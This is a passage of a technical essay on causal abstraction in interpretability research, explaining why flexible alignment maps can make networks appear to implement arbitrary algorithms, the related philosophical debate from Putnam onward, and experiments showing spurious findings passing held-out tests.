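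The next step is to place the mixtures. In a mixture, the spare coordinate identifies the base and the other coordinates identify the sources, so together they determine the output y* that the algorithm predicts. By reachability, there is at least one activation for which y* is the network's most probable output, with probability m₁, while the runner-up has probability m₂. A neural network is continuous, so a small enough change to this activation moves the output probabilities by less than (m₁ − m₂)/2, and y* remains the most probable output. Every activation in some ball around the original is therefore suitable. The ball contains uncountably many activations and the network already uses only countably many, so there is always an unused one for another mixture.

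The map must also be defined on the rest of the space. It can pair the remaining activations and codes in any way that keeps it invertible, because no interchange intervention reaches them.

When an algorithm's variables sit in several layers, Sutter and colleagues build the map from the first layer to the last. At each layer they make sure that every variable can be read from its own coordinate, that the spare coordinates still determine all earlier variables, and that the network will give the right output without further interventions. Each layer needs a spare coordinate to meet these conditions. The argument also assumes that later layers keep the artificial activations created by earlier interventions distinct, which injectivity on real inputs alone does not ensure. The proof is most secure when all the variables sit in one layer, as in the XOR example or the algorithm that computes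 both equalities.

### How realistic are the conditions?

Countability is the easiest condition to accept. Texts are finite strings from a finite vocabulary, and an image has finitely many pixels, each with finitely many possible values. The equality task's inputs are vectors of real numbers, which are uncountable in theory, but a computer can represent only finitely many of them.

Finite precision is a bigger problem for another part of the proof, because a single coordinate of a real language model cannot identify every possible text. A 32-bit coordinate has at most about 4.3 billion values, while a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token sequences. This matters little for an actual test, which uses a finite list of examples and needs only a distinct value for each.

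Injectivity matters more, because an algorithm can fail the test if the layer has lost information. Suppose a layer in a XOR network carried only the sum a + b. The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) would then produce the same activation, so swapping one for the other as the source could not change the result. But with base (0, 0), Algorithm 1 predicts 0 for the source (0, 1) and 1 for the source (1, 0), and no map can satisfy both predictions. Because of all such conflicts, Algorithm 1 can score at most 10 out of 16, however flexible the map. An algorithm that stored v = a XOR b could still score 16.

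For transformers with random weights, Sutter and colleagues prove that injectivity holds with probability 1. They consider how a feed-forward block could make two different vectors at the same position in the text equal. The block adds its result to its input, so the vectors stay different if it adds the same amount to both. If it adds different amounts, the sums can be equal only when one particular weight has exactly the value that cancels the difference. A weight drawn from a continuous distribution has zero probability of taking that exact value. There are only countably many pairs of vectors to consider, and countably many events of probability zero have a combined probability of zero. A similar argument works for the embedding layer and for attention.

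This proof covers the vectors at all positions taken together. Sutter and colleagues only conjecture that injectivity also holds for the last token's vector alone. They assume exact real arithmetic, and a result about random weights does not directly apply to trained weights.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) extends the claim to trained language models. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) is more guarded. It notes that a transformer's linear maps, normalisation layers and attention operations are not injective on arbitrary inputs, but it counts language models as invertible on the restricted set of inputs they actually receive. Its practical test is whether someone can find a function that recovers the input. The restricted sense is the relevant one here because the theorem needs injectivity only on real inputs, at least for variables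 in one layer.

Plain feed-forward networks have less protection against giving different inputs the same activations. Many use a non-linear function called ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero and so can erase differences, and they may have no direct path that adds a layer's input back to its output. Sutter and colleagues therefore tested their trained equality network by computing its activations for 1,280,000 random inputs. They repeated this with ten random seeds and found no two activations alike.

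They also measured how close activations came to each other. The closest pairs of inputs were about 0.085 apart. In the first hidden layer, the closest pairs with the same values for both equalities were only 0.0006 apart, compared with 0.011 for pairs that differed in at least one equality. By the third layer, these distances were 0.0003 and 0.015. So the network keeps unnecessary details, but as very small differences. These differences are large enough for a proof, but quite possibly too small for a trained map to use.

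Reachability can fail in the last layers of a language model. For example, if the last activation is a single number h and three possible outputs have the scores −h, 0.5h and h, the second output never has the single highest score. The same can happen to a token when a model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens using a vector with far fewer dimensions. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but cite evidence from Grivas and colleagues that it rarely affects real language models.

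The room condition mostly excludes algorithms that are too deep. A layer of 16 neurons can hold 15 variables, but only if none depends on another. A chain of ten intermediate steps, each using the result of the one before, needs ten layers. Large models have room for most algorithms a person would want to write down.

The last condition, that the network solves the task, is needed because a source identical to the base leaves the network unchanged. If the network's ordinary answer is wrong, it cannot match an algorithm that is always right. A randomly initialised network will usually fail this condition, but the failure only affects pairs in which the base and the source are the same. A XOR network that met the other conditions and got all four inputs wrong could still score 12 out of 16, since the map determines the outcome whenever the base and the source differ. With 1,000 equally likely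 inputs, identical pairs make up one pair in a thousand, and the score could reach at least 99.9 per cent. This helps explain high scores on random networks, although the argument concerns the best possible map and not one that a researcher has trained.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies to any algorithm that gives the same answers as the network on every ordinary input, so a network that computes XOR can't be matched to an algorithm for AND. Researchers can still reject an algorithm that fails to predict the network's answers on these inputs, and they don't need an alignment map to do so.

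The interventions also only insert values that some input, perhaps with earlier interventions, would produce. In the XOR example, no intervention inserts 2.5 into the first coordinate, so the map could send (2.5, 1) anywhere. The theorem does not extend to a stricter definition of abstraction that lets a researcher set the variables to arbitrary values. It also guarantees a match only for the most probable output, not for the network's probabilities.

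The theorem proves only that such a map exists. Sutter and colleagues describe the map they construct as a form of "extreme overfitting" that requires perfect information about the network and its activations. The theorem does not guarantee that gradient descent could find such a map from a limited number of examples, or that a map fitted to some examples would work on others.

The XOR example also shows the second problem. The 12 mixtures are independent of each other, so a map exists for each of the 2¹² = 4,096 ways of assigning outputs to them, most of which correspond to no sensible algorithm. Even if a map fits eleven mixtures correctly, you can't infer from that whether it fits the twelfth. If a trained map does well on pairs that weren't used to fit it, the explanation must lie outside the theorem, in the form of the map, the way it was fitted, or regularities in the network and the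 data. Sutter and colleagues found that their trained maps often generalised in this way, and they list the reason as an open question.

The constructed map may also be highly discontinuous when there are infinitely many inputs, unlike the reversible networks that researchers train. But requiring smoothness alone rules out no algorithm on a finite test, because in two or more dimensions a smooth invertible map can carry any finite set of points to any other set of the same size. Limiting how complicated the map may be, or how far an intervention may push the network from its usual activations, could rule some out.

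### Putnam's argument and the role of counterfactuals

Philosophers had a version of this dispute long before alignment maps existed. In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. If he is right, we learn very little about the mind by calling it a computation, because a rock performs the same computation.

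We can choose the mapping after the fact. Suppose a rock passes through four distinct physical states, p₁ to p₄, in four seconds, and an automaton runs through the states A, B, A, B. If we define A as "p₁ or p₃" and B as "p₂ or p₄", the rock has gone through the same sequence as the automaton. The same method works for any other automaton and rock.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, argued that this reasoning fails, and that it exposes the lack of a good account of implementation. The mapping only describes what the rock happened to do. A real implementation must also support counterfactuals: if the system had been in another state or received another input, it would have moved to the state the automaton's rules require. Chalmers also proposed a class of automata whose states have several components. A physical system implements one of these only if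 separate parts of the system correspond to the components and affect one another as the rules describe.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, rejected the appeal to counterfactuals and defended a weaker version of Putnam's result, in which every open system implements the trace of an automaton over a finite period. This weaker result would be of little use for interpretability, because a researcher usually wants to know what a network would do if something inside it were different, and the trace of one run doesn't contain that information.

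Interchange interventions seem to be what Chalmers asked for, because each one tests a counterfactual, and a perfect IIA means that all the tested counterfactuals are true. Theorem 1 is also much narrower than Putnam's claim. It applies only to networks that solve the task and represent different inputs differently, so it would not cover a rock.

Yet the counterfactuals don't settle which algorithm is right. In the XOR example with base (0, 0), "if v had been 1, the output would have been 1" is true of the network under either map. But the map determines which physical change counts as setting v to a given value. Swapping in the first coordinate from the source (0, 1) puts the layer at (−10, 1) under the map for Algorithm 1, which counts as setting v to 0. Under the map for Algorithm 2, the same swap puts the layer at (10, 1), which counts as setting v to 1. Each map's builder picked the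 activation because it leads to the desired output. Interventions show how the later layers actually respond to strange activations, but they give no reason to describe those activations as values of v.

Requiring separate parts runs into the same difficulty. An alignment map gives each variable its own coordinate, but a flexible map can define a coordinate using every neuron in the layer. Counting only individual neurons or groups of neurons as parts would rule out this construction, but it would also rule out many findings that seem good, such as the rotated "p and q" network, because they need a change of coordinates too. The requirement therefore depends on which changes of coordinates are allowed, and that cannot be determined from counterfactuals alone.

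### Implementation without explanation

Geiger and Icard helped to develop the theory of causal abstraction. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) connect the theorem to Putnam's argument and accept the result. They are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm whenever some invertible change of variables makes the interventions match, even when nothing restricts that change.

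They illustrate this with a circuit for the hierarchical equality task. One part computes whether the first two objects are equal (the left equality), and another computes the final answer directly from all four objects. The output copies that answer. No part computes whether the last two objects are equal (the right equality). But the right equality is true exactly when the left equality and the final answer have the same value, so the values of the two parts can be translated into the left and right equalities. Under this translation, the circuit matches the algorithm that computes both equalities.

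The interventions become awkward because, to make the left equality false without changing the right one, a researcher has to fix the first part at false and replace the second part's rule with one that computes whether the last two objects differ. Geiger and colleagues understand why many people would say that this circuit doesn't really use the algorithm, but they think this intuition concerns explanation. For control, they consider the translation sufficient, because a researcher can use it to produce every effect that the algorithm predicts and to change one variable without disturbing the others. They suggest reading the proof of Theorem 1 as a recipe for controlling a network.

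On their view, a good explanation has to do more, because people rarely care about one fixed list of inputs and outputs. They see a small sample of a system's behaviour and want to predict the rest, and they may also want to know how the system will behave after further training. The task often has vague boundaries too. Suppose a child can tell whether two pairs of shapes and faces show the same relation, and we explain this by saying she compares two equalities. We would expect her to manage with arrows pointing up and down as well, provided she can tell the arrows apart. If she can't, her internal state at best represented sameness of faces rather than sameness in general.

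An algorithm supports such predictions only if the system's ordinary processing carries new inputs to the right variables. Geiger and colleagues think this is unlikely when the map relies on activations that are foreign to how the system works. The map in the XOR example is an extreme case, since it has only 16 entries and covers no other cases.

This reply is convincing about what the theorem puts in doubt, but it makes "implements" a rather weak claim. If every network that meets the five conditions implements every suitable algorithm, then saying that a particular network implements a particular algorithm adds nothing once we know the conditions hold. Interpretability researchers usually mean more than that. Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is not enough without assumptions about how networks encode information, while Geiger and colleagues conclude that it is enough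 for implementation but not for explanation. They differ mostly over where the missing requirement belongs, and both treat generalisation as a large part of it.

Geiger and colleagues give no general test for the harder practical problem of telling a foreign map from a native one, and they expect the right restrictions to vary with the kind of system and task. They take some comfort from how hard the trivial maps are to find, writing that even reversible networks with many layers could not learn them. That is true for the algorithm that copies x₁, where trained maps stayed near chance, but not for the algorithms that compute one or both equalities, for which Sutter and colleagues trained maps that scored close to perfect in every layer.

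## What happens when flexible alignment maps are trained on real networks?

Theorem 1 leaves open whether gradient descent can find a suitable alignment map. Sutter and colleagues tested this by repeating the original DAS experiments with more powerful maps, and then turning to language models. Gradient descent usually found a suitable map, even for networks that could not do the task.

### The three maps

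The first map is the identity, which has nothing to train, so the researchers search for the right neurons. The search adds one neuron at a time to each variable's group, choosing the one that lowers the loss most, up to a size limit. The second map is an orthogonal matrix, trained as in the original DAS.

The third is a reversible residual network, or RevNet. Each of its layers splits the vector into two halves, u and v, and computes

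$$u' = u + F(v), \qquad v' = v + G(u'),$$

where F and G are small neural networks. Neither has to be invertible, because one can undo the layer by subtraction: first v = v′ − G(u′), then u = u′ − F(v). For the main experiments on the equality task, Sutter and colleagues used ten layers and gave F and G a hidden size of 16.

### The equality network

The network has three hidden layers of 16 neurons, and each of the four objects is a list of four numbers between −0.5 and 0.5. After training, it answered more than 99 per cent of ordinary inputs correctly. For each candidate algorithm, the researchers generated 1,280,000 interventions to train the maps and 10,000 to test them. For the algorithm with two variables, a third of the interventions replaced the left equality, a third replaced the right, and a third replaced both.

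With linear maps, IIA fell substantially in the third layer for the algorithms that compute one or both equalities, the same pattern as in 2023. With the RevNet, the best of ten runs had close to perfect IIA in every layer, so the difference between layers disappears once the map is powerful enough.

There is a simple reason why linear maps have to fail in the third layer. By the definition that Sutter and colleagues give, only one matrix multiplication remains after that layer, so the network answers "true" when a weighted sum of the activation exceeds some threshold t. If the map is linear and we swap the left equality, this sum splits into a part a that depends on the source and a part b that depends on the base. Write a₁ or a₀ according to whether the source's left equality is true or false, and b₁ or b₀ for the base's right equality. To match the algorithm, we need

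$$a_1 + b_1 > t, \quad a_0 + b_0 > t, \quad a_1 + b_0 < t, \quad a_0 + b_1 < t.$$

Adding the first two conditions gives a total above 2t, and adding the last two gives the same total below 2t, so at most three of the four can hold. If the four combinations are equally common, as the sampling suggests, no linear map can score above 75 per cent.

A RevNet can align the third layer with the algorithm, but only because its inverse performs the algorithm's last step, comparing the two equalities. They enter the inverse as separate coordinates, and a weighted sum cannot compare them afterwards.

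Sutter and colleagues then varied the power of the map and how much the network had been trained. Single-layer RevNets did better with a larger hidden size and with more coordinates per variable. On networks with random weights, the most powerful map reached an IIA of over 80 per cent in the best of five runs, where guessing would give about 50. That is well short of perfect, but far too high for networks that have learned nothing. Later layers of these untrained networks were easier to align than earlier ones. As the networks trained, simpler maps gradually caught up.

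### Networks built to use a known algorithm

One could argue that the RevNet had found something real that rotations miss, since nobody knows for certain which algorithm an ordinary trained network uses. That argument is harder to make about an experiment in the same paper's appendix, where the researchers chose the network's algorithm themselves.

The task compares six objects in three pairs. L is true when the first two objects are equal, M when the middle two are, and R when the last two are. The answer is "(L and M) or (M and R)", which is equivalent to "M and (L or R)" by the distributive law. One algorithm, And-Or-And, stores "L and M" and "M and R". The other, And-Or, stores M and "L or R".

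The researchers trained one network to carry And-Or-And's two variables in its second layer and another to carry And-Or's. They did this by running DAS in reverse, fixing the map as the identity and using gradient descent to change the network's weights until interventions on chosen neurons had the predicted effects. They then froze each network and fitted maps for both algorithms. The table gives the approximate IIA in the second layer.

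| Algorithm the network was trained to use | Map | IIA for And-Or-And | IIA for And-Or |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | Identity or linear | Perfect | 75% |
| And-Or-And | RevNet | Near-perfect | Near-perfect |
| And-Or | Identity or linear | 65% | Perfect |
| And-Or | RevNet | Perfect | Perfect |

The simple maps pick the right algorithm both times, although the wrong one still scores above chance. The RevNet can hardly tell them apart.

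In the first network, the RevNet must also have recovered M from information in the activation outside the two intended variables, "L and M" and "M and R". And-Or needs M, but those two variables don't determine it. Both are false whenever M is false, but they are also both false when M is true and L and R are false.

### Indirect objects in language models

The second set of experiments uses indirect object identification, a task that Wang and colleagues popularised in interpretability research. The model reads about two people, one of whom gives something to the other, and has to name the recipient. After "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", it should continue with "Juana". Sutter and colleagues treat the first tokens of the two names as the only possible answers, so guessing is right about half the time.

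If the first name is A and the second is B, the sentence about the mango follows the pattern ABBA, since Kristi (B) is the giver and Juana (A) the recipient. If Juana were the giver, the pattern would be ABAB. The proposed algorithm has a single intermediate variable, which records whether the pattern is ABAB. The algorithm outputs B if it is and A otherwise. If the mango sentence is the base and an ABAB sentence about two other people is the source, the algorithm predicts "Kristi" after the swap, because the pattern comes from the source and the names from the base.

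Sutter and colleagues used Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Pythia is a family of language models whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. The team intervened at the middle layer, assigned half of that layer's coordinates to the variable, and trained each map for two passes over a million interventions.

With random weights, models of all four sizes reached a near-perfect IIA. After full training, only the two larger models could do the task, yet the researchers could align the algorithm with the two smaller ones as well. The smaller models aligned less well after learning to predict text than they had with random weights. Sutter and colleagues suggest that small models saturate late in training, so that their activations concentrate in a few directions, making it harder for the map to extract the relevant information.

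The 410-million-parameter model only started to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer RevNet scored close to 100 per cent at every checkpoint, including the randomly initialised one. A four-layer RevNet did nearly as well but dipped at step 1,000, when the model may have been predicting common words and mostly ignoring the context. RevNets with one or two layers reached a perfect score later in training. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only with the fully trained model, and their score roughly followed the model's accuracy on the task.

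The linear maps' score rises as the model learns. Sutter and colleagues find it intuitive that linear maps therefore measure the right thing, but say they can't justify this formally. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too may learn part of the task.

The test sentences in these experiments were not in the training set, but the names in them were, and this overlap matters a lot for the random model.

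### How IIA can exceed the network's accuracy

It may seem impossible for a model that fails a task to match an algorithm that always solves it. If nobody intervenes, the map and its inverse cancel:

$$\phi^{-1}(\phi(h)) = h.$$

The network then gives its usual answer, right or wrong. Suppose a fraction q of the test examples involves no intervention, and the network's ordinary accuracy on them is a. Then

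$$\text{IIA} \le qa + (1 - q).$$

With a quarter of the examples left alone and a network that guesses, the ceiling would be 87.5 per cent.

In the equality experiments q is zero, because every example contains an intervention, and the description of the indirect object experiments likewise mentions only interventions. The ceiling is therefore 100 per cent, and the network's ordinary answers never enter the score. (Pairs in which the source happens to equal the base are too rare to matter here.)

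The map can correct the model's mistakes even when a swap changes nothing in the algorithm. Suppose the base and the source are different sentences, both with the pattern ABBA. The algorithm's variable keeps its value, so the predicted output is the correct answer for the base. But half of the coordinates now come from the source, so the activation is new, and the inverse map can send it to a point that produces the right name, even for the kind of sentence the model gets wrong by itself.

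If a map only revealed what the model already computes, swaps of this kind should preserve most of the model's mistakes. An IIA far above the model's accuracy is therefore a strong sign that the map has contributed something, but an IIA close to the model's accuracy doesn't rule this out. The networks trained to use a known algorithm answered over 99.9 per cent of ordinary inputs correctly, so even a perfect IIA for the wrong algorithm would have been barely above their accuracy.

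### When training fails

Training failed for the algorithm that copies x₁, although the theorem covers that algorithm. Test IIA stayed around 50 per cent with every map, including the ten-layer RevNet.

Sutter and colleagues found that the map had failed to fit even its training examples. On the full training set of 1,280,000 interventions, IIA did not exceed 55 per cent. When they cut the training set to 1,000 interventions, the same kind of map reached over 99 per cent on those examples. They conclude that the RevNet probably lacks the capacity for the complicated function that the proof describes. It could not memorise the full training set, and it had not learned a general rule that would make memorising unnecessary.

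The tiny distances between activations, described in the previous section, fit this explanation, because a map for this algorithm would have to amplify them to recover x₁. Results from earlier checkpoints fit it too. The maps had some success with this algorithm during the first half of training, especially in the third layer, and then lost it, as would be expected if the network gradually compresses details it doesn't need. The explanation is still an inference, and a natural way to test it would be to check whether a much larger RevNet succeeds.

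Geiger and colleagues expected the maps behind the theorem to be gerrymandered and quite complex, and this seems right for the copying algorithm. The successful maps must work differently. With eight coordinates for each equality, for example, the two variables fill the 16-dimensional layer, but the construction in the proof needs a spare coordinate. Gradient descent therefore found maps that are simple enough to learn and that also work on new examples, rather than the lookup table from the proof.

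A low IIA can also mean that training stopped too soon. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on the random 31-million-parameter model, the loss plateaued between steps 4,000 and 6,000, then suddenly dropped. The full run was about 7,800 steps (two passes through a million interventions in batches of 256), so the drop came in the last quarter. A researcher who had stopped at step 5,000 would have reported that the algorithm did not fit. For the two smallest models, higher numerical precision and a larger learning rate were crucial for getting the maps to converge.

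They also repeated the experiment on five versions of the 410-million-parameter model, trained from different random seeds. One version never learned the task. Another learned it, but no map aligned with it. The researchers attribute this to the map's training, because they had not tuned the settings extensively. A failed search, like a successful one, is therefore only weak evidence about whether a network uses an algorithm.

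### Larger models

Other researchers have tried non-linear methods on larger models in a shared competition for locating causal variables. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods from one team, both extensions of DAS. One adds a small non-linear neural network, and the other adds a single non-linear function. The team looked for variables that represent a city's continent, country and language in Llama-3.1 8B, which has about 20 times as many parameters as the largest Pythia model above. Averaged over layers and datasets, ordinary DAS had an IIA of 75, 58 and 63 per cent for these variables. The method with the extra network scored 83, 70 and 72 per cent, and the simpler one was about as good.

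The gains were smaller on multiple-choice questions. For the position of the right answer in the same model, IIA rose from 77 to 81 per cent. On two-digit addition, DAS scored almost the same as the simpler method (54 against 53 per cent) for the variable that records whether to carry a one.

These results don't settle whether the extra accuracy comes from the model or from the method. The competition did not score the methods on randomly initialised models. The team also used the extra network only while training the map, so part of the improvement may come from better training. Citing the theorem, Arad and colleagues warn that a non-linear method might find features the model doesn't contain, and they ask for more controls.

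*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, returns to the carrying variable. Llama-3.1 8B solves over 99 per cent of two-digit additions, but rotations fail to align it with an algorithm that has a separate variable for the carried 1. The study then used a slightly more flexible map, which could also apply any invertible linear transformation to two of the activation's coordinates after the rotation. Swapping one of these transformed coordinates gave high accuracy on held-out interventions, even though the map was entirely linear.

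They then examined the plane formed by those two coordinates at layer 20, where the intervention worked best. The prompts separated along one diagonal into additions with a carry and additions without. Moving an activation along the other diagonal raised or lowered the model's answer by ten. The map turned a difference along the first diagonal into a movement along the second.

If the model relied on this plane for carrying, deleting it should make addition less accurate. Accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while deleting random planes left it at 99.1 on average. Language models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part, as *Parasite Features* acknowledges, so the small drop isn't conclusive. The same type of map also worked on Pythia-1B for a made-up grammar rule that feminine subjects take plural verbs, which a competent model of English wouldn't be expected to follow.

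## Why can a spurious finding pass a test on held-out data?

Sutter and colleagues left open why their trained maps so often work on new interventions, even in untrained networks. For any network, part of the answer is that held-out accuracy measures how well the network and the method perform together, so a high score doesn't show which of them supplied the rule.

### One score for two components

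Let f be the part of the network that turns an input x into an activation, let g be the probe, and let t be the correct label. On a distribution D of examples, held-out accuracy is an estimate of

$$P_{(x,t)\sim D}\big[\,g(f(x)) = t\,\big].$$

This expression depends on the network and the probe only through the combination g(f(x)), so two pairs of network and probe with the same combination get the same score on every test set. For example, with the single neuron from the section on probes, the probe has to compute whether two symbols are equal. A different neuron could already hold 1 for equal symbols and 0 for unequal ones, and its probe would only copy that value. Both pairs are right on every input, although the probe compares the symbols in the first pair and the network compares them in the second.

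IIA has the same form with more parts. The early layers, the alignment map, the swap, the inverse map and the later layers act in sequence, and the researcher scores only the final output. The inverse map held the answers in the XOR example, but the later layers might compute them in another network with the same IIA.

If a method scores 99 per cent whether or not the network computes the variable, that score is no evidence that it does. A success is more informative when the method usually fails on networks that do not compute the variable.

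### Learning the task from the activations

A flexible method can score well on a network that doesn't compute the variable because the method can learn to compute it. When f is injective, training a probe on labelled activations is an ordinary supervised learning problem with the inputs written in an unusual code. A flexible learner with enough examples can often learn the rule that determines the labels, and that rule also works on new examples. But the code can make the rule too hard to learn, as probably happened with the algorithm that copies x₁.

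Passing a held-out test rules out pure memorisation, because a map that had only stored its training interventions would have no basis for predicting new ones. In the equality task, the numbers come from a continuous range, so practically no test object should have occurred in training, and a map that scores well has learned something general about equality. If the network has random weights, the map must have learned this largely from the outputs it was trained to produce, because nobody had trained the network to compare anything.

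### What a larger test set adds

More test cases make the score more precise. In lecture notes on statistical learning, Bloch, Davenport and Romberg (2024) apply Hoeffding's inequality to a single classifier chosen in advance. If its true accuracy is a, and its accuracy on n independent test cases is â, then

$$P\big(|\hat a - a| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

To get a margin of error, set the right side to a small probability δ and solve for ε, as the 2017 notes for the same course at Georgia Tech (2017) do:

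$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 95 per cent confidence (δ = 0.05) and 10,000 cases, the number Sutter and colleagues used for testing on the equality task, the margin is 1.36 percentage points. With 100 cases it would be 13.6 points, and with a million it would be 0.14 points.

If a map scores 99 per cent on 10,000 cases, its true accuracy on the distribution they were drawn from is very probably above 97.5 per cent. But this calculation does not depend on what happens inside the classifier. The two probes for equal symbols both have a true accuracy of 100 per cent, so even an infinite test set would give them identical scores.

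The margin of error is also accurate only if the cases are independent. If a researcher builds 10,000 interventions by pairing up a few hundred sentences, many of the cases share sentences, so the real uncertainty is larger.

### A table of names

An invented version of the indirect object task has 100 names and 50 sentence templates. Two different names can fill each template in 9,900 ways, counting order, and either person can be the giver, so there are 990,000 possible sentences. A researcher trains a method on 10,000 of them and tests it on 10,000 others.

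Suppose the network has random weights, and its activation carries a separate, arbitrary code for each name in each of the three positions. The method could succeed with a 300-entry table that translates these codes into names, plus a rule that answers with the second person if the giver is the first, and with the first person otherwise.

In ten thousand training sentences, each of this table's 300 entries comes up about 100 times, so it's extremely unlikely that any would be missing. The method then gets every test sentence right, although it has never seen any of them.

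The held-out test rules out a table of whole sentences, because the training set covers only about one per cent of the possible sentences, but it can't detect a table of names. The method supplies both the translation and the rule, and needs only 300 distinguishable codes from the network.

Sutter and colleagues' main experiment on this task also reused training names in the test sentences, and their map for the random model failed when the test names were new. A learned map doesn't have to contain a literal table. The example only shows that new sentences are a weaker test than they seem when everything in them appeared in training.

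### Structure in the data and structure in the network

In the cases so far, the method supplied the rule by learning it from labels. Structure can also come from the data. Activations are functions of the inputs, so regularities in the inputs tend to reappear in the activations, whether or not the network uses them.

Suppose every input is a pair of numbers (x, y), and y equals x² in all the available data. The network copies both numbers into its hidden layer and outputs their sum. A researcher who plots the hidden activations finds a parabola, and a probe can predict the second neuron from the first. The pattern also holds on held-out data, because those pairs lie on the same parabola. But the network never squares anything, and given the pair (2, 0), it would still output the correct sum, 2.

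Real data contain far more regularities than a network of limited size can use. A full description of the activations could therefore be longer and more complex than a description of what the network does with them.

Even when a network uses some structure, held-out data may not show how the network divides it up. For example, a layer might represent blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, while later layers use colour and shape separately. Sparse autoencoders learn a dictionary of entries and rebuild each activation from a few of them. They could describe this layer with either of two dictionaries. One has an entry for each combination of colour and shape, so each object activates one entry. The other has entries for blue, red, square and circle, so each object activates two. Both can rebuild held-out activations equally well, but the preference for few active entries favours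 the first, which doesn't match how the later layers use the information.

The difference between the two dictionaries matters little if the aim is to know which concepts are present, since "red" just means "red square or red circle". But the dictionaries suggest different steps of computation, so the choice between them matters more when describing those steps is the aim.

An intervention can show whether the network uses a structure, as long as it changes only that structure. A flexible map can break this condition by connecting an unused pattern to a direction that does affect the output. This apparently happened with the carried 1 in Llama-3.1 8B.

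### Two inputs that always agree

The data can be misleading even when the interventions are exact. For example, suppose a tiny network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. One middle unit copies x₁ and another copies x₂. The output copies the first middle unit, so x₁ determines the output and x₂ has no effect.

Now suppose the only inputs that ever occur are (0, 0) and (1, 1). A researcher proposes an algorithm with one input, one intermediate variable that copies the input, and one output that copies the intermediate variable. She correctly matches the intermediate variable to the first middle unit, but matches the algorithm's input to x₂. The table compares the network with her algorithm.

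| Input (x₁, x₂) | Intermediate variable | Network's output | Algorithm's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | left alone | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | set to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | left alone | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | set to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | left alone | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | left alone | 0 | 1 |

The first four rows are all the checks that can make a difference on the inputs that occur. The algorithm passes every one, but it is wrong about which input causes the output. The last two rows show the mistake, but no held-out test would contain them. The mistake does not come from a flexible map, since every variable here corresponds to a single unit.

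One reply is that this problem is nothing special, because causal models always depend on assumptions about the inputs. If an algorithm matches a network on a finite list of inputs, one can always build a second network that behaves identically on those inputs but adds 1 to its output for some other input. The algorithm still matches the second network everywhere it was checked, but fails elsewhere. No finite set of checks can therefore guarantee generalisation without further assumptions.

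But the puzzle concerns more than generalisation. The algorithm may well be a good account of what the second network does on the listed inputs, whereas in the puzzle it gives the wrong cause even for (0, 0) and (1, 1). The failure on (1, 0) only reveals this error.

Another reply is to keep the algorithm but say that it applies only when x₁ = x₂. This has some merit, because networks often learn shortcuts that work on typical inputs, and an account of typical behaviour is worth having. The condition makes all the predictions correct, but it doesn't make x₂ the cause, so it doesn't help a researcher who wants to know the mechanism. It is probably most useful for acknowledging that nobody has checked inputs where x₁ and x₂ differ.

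Geiger and colleagues raise a related worry in their work on computational explanation, that a variable researchers find with trained tools might exist only on the narrow distribution used to find it. They think this worry becomes more pressing as the tools become more powerful and better able to overfit.

The same ambiguity can arise by accident in image data. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, used images of three handwritten digits. If the first digit is below 5, it selects the second digit; otherwise, it selects the third. The label is whether the selected digit is at least 5. In the training images, digits of 5 or more are always reddish and lower digits are always greenish, so a network could get every label right using either shape or colour.

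Convolutional networks trained on up to 60,000 of these images made no errors on held-out ones. Khanzadeh and colleagues then edited one digit at a time, for example by changing its colour. The networks' outputs differed from the shape-based labels on 26 per cent of edits, exactly as often as a colour-based rule's do, because the networks had learned to use colour.

The paper also proves that more data of the same kind cannot help. Let P and P′ be two models that agree on everything that can occur in the data but disagree on a fraction d of the possible edits. The data look the same whichever model is true, so a learner will reach the same conclusions either way. On every edit where P and P′ disagree, those conclusions contradict at least one of them. The learner must therefore be wrong on at least d/2 of the edits for at least one of the two models, however many examples it has seen. If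 d is 26 per cent, the learner is wrong on at least 13 per cent of the edits for that model.

Breaking the correlation even slightly made a large difference. When one digit in ten had a random colour, the error on edits fell to 3 per cent as the training set grew.

Khanzadeh and colleagues also audited networks from the outside, using a list of candidate descriptions of what each network relies on. Held-out accuracy was misleading, because the networks that relied on colour scored highest, at 100 per cent. The successful method was to choose edits on which the remaining candidates disagreed. An average of 13.6 interventions per image was enough to determine how a network would respond to every edit up to a certain size, provided that the list included a correct description.

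The procedure could fail without warning when all the candidates were wrong about the same unit. The researchers built networks that bypassed a unit on which every candidate relied. Because the candidates agreed about that unit, nothing prompted the procedure to test it. At the larger of the edit limits they tried, 97 per cent of audits meant to cover the unit ended with a false guarantee.

### Choosing the best of many methods

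The discussion so far assumes that researchers test one method and report its score. In practice, they try several layers, token positions, map sizes and random seeds, and the score they report may be the best of many. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, recalls a cartoon about testing jelly beans for a link with acne. Anyone who tests enough colours will eventually find one that appears to be linked.

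If the list of candidates is fixed before anyone looks at the test set, the correction is small. Allowing each of k candidates an equal share of the error probability gives a margin of

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 10,000 test cases, the margin grows from 1.4 points for one candidate to 1.7 for ten and 2.3 for a thousand. Sutter and colleagues report the best of ten runs on the equality task, but luck in the test set can explain little of the gap between chance and a near-perfect score. With 100 test cases and a thousand candidates, the margin would be 23 points.

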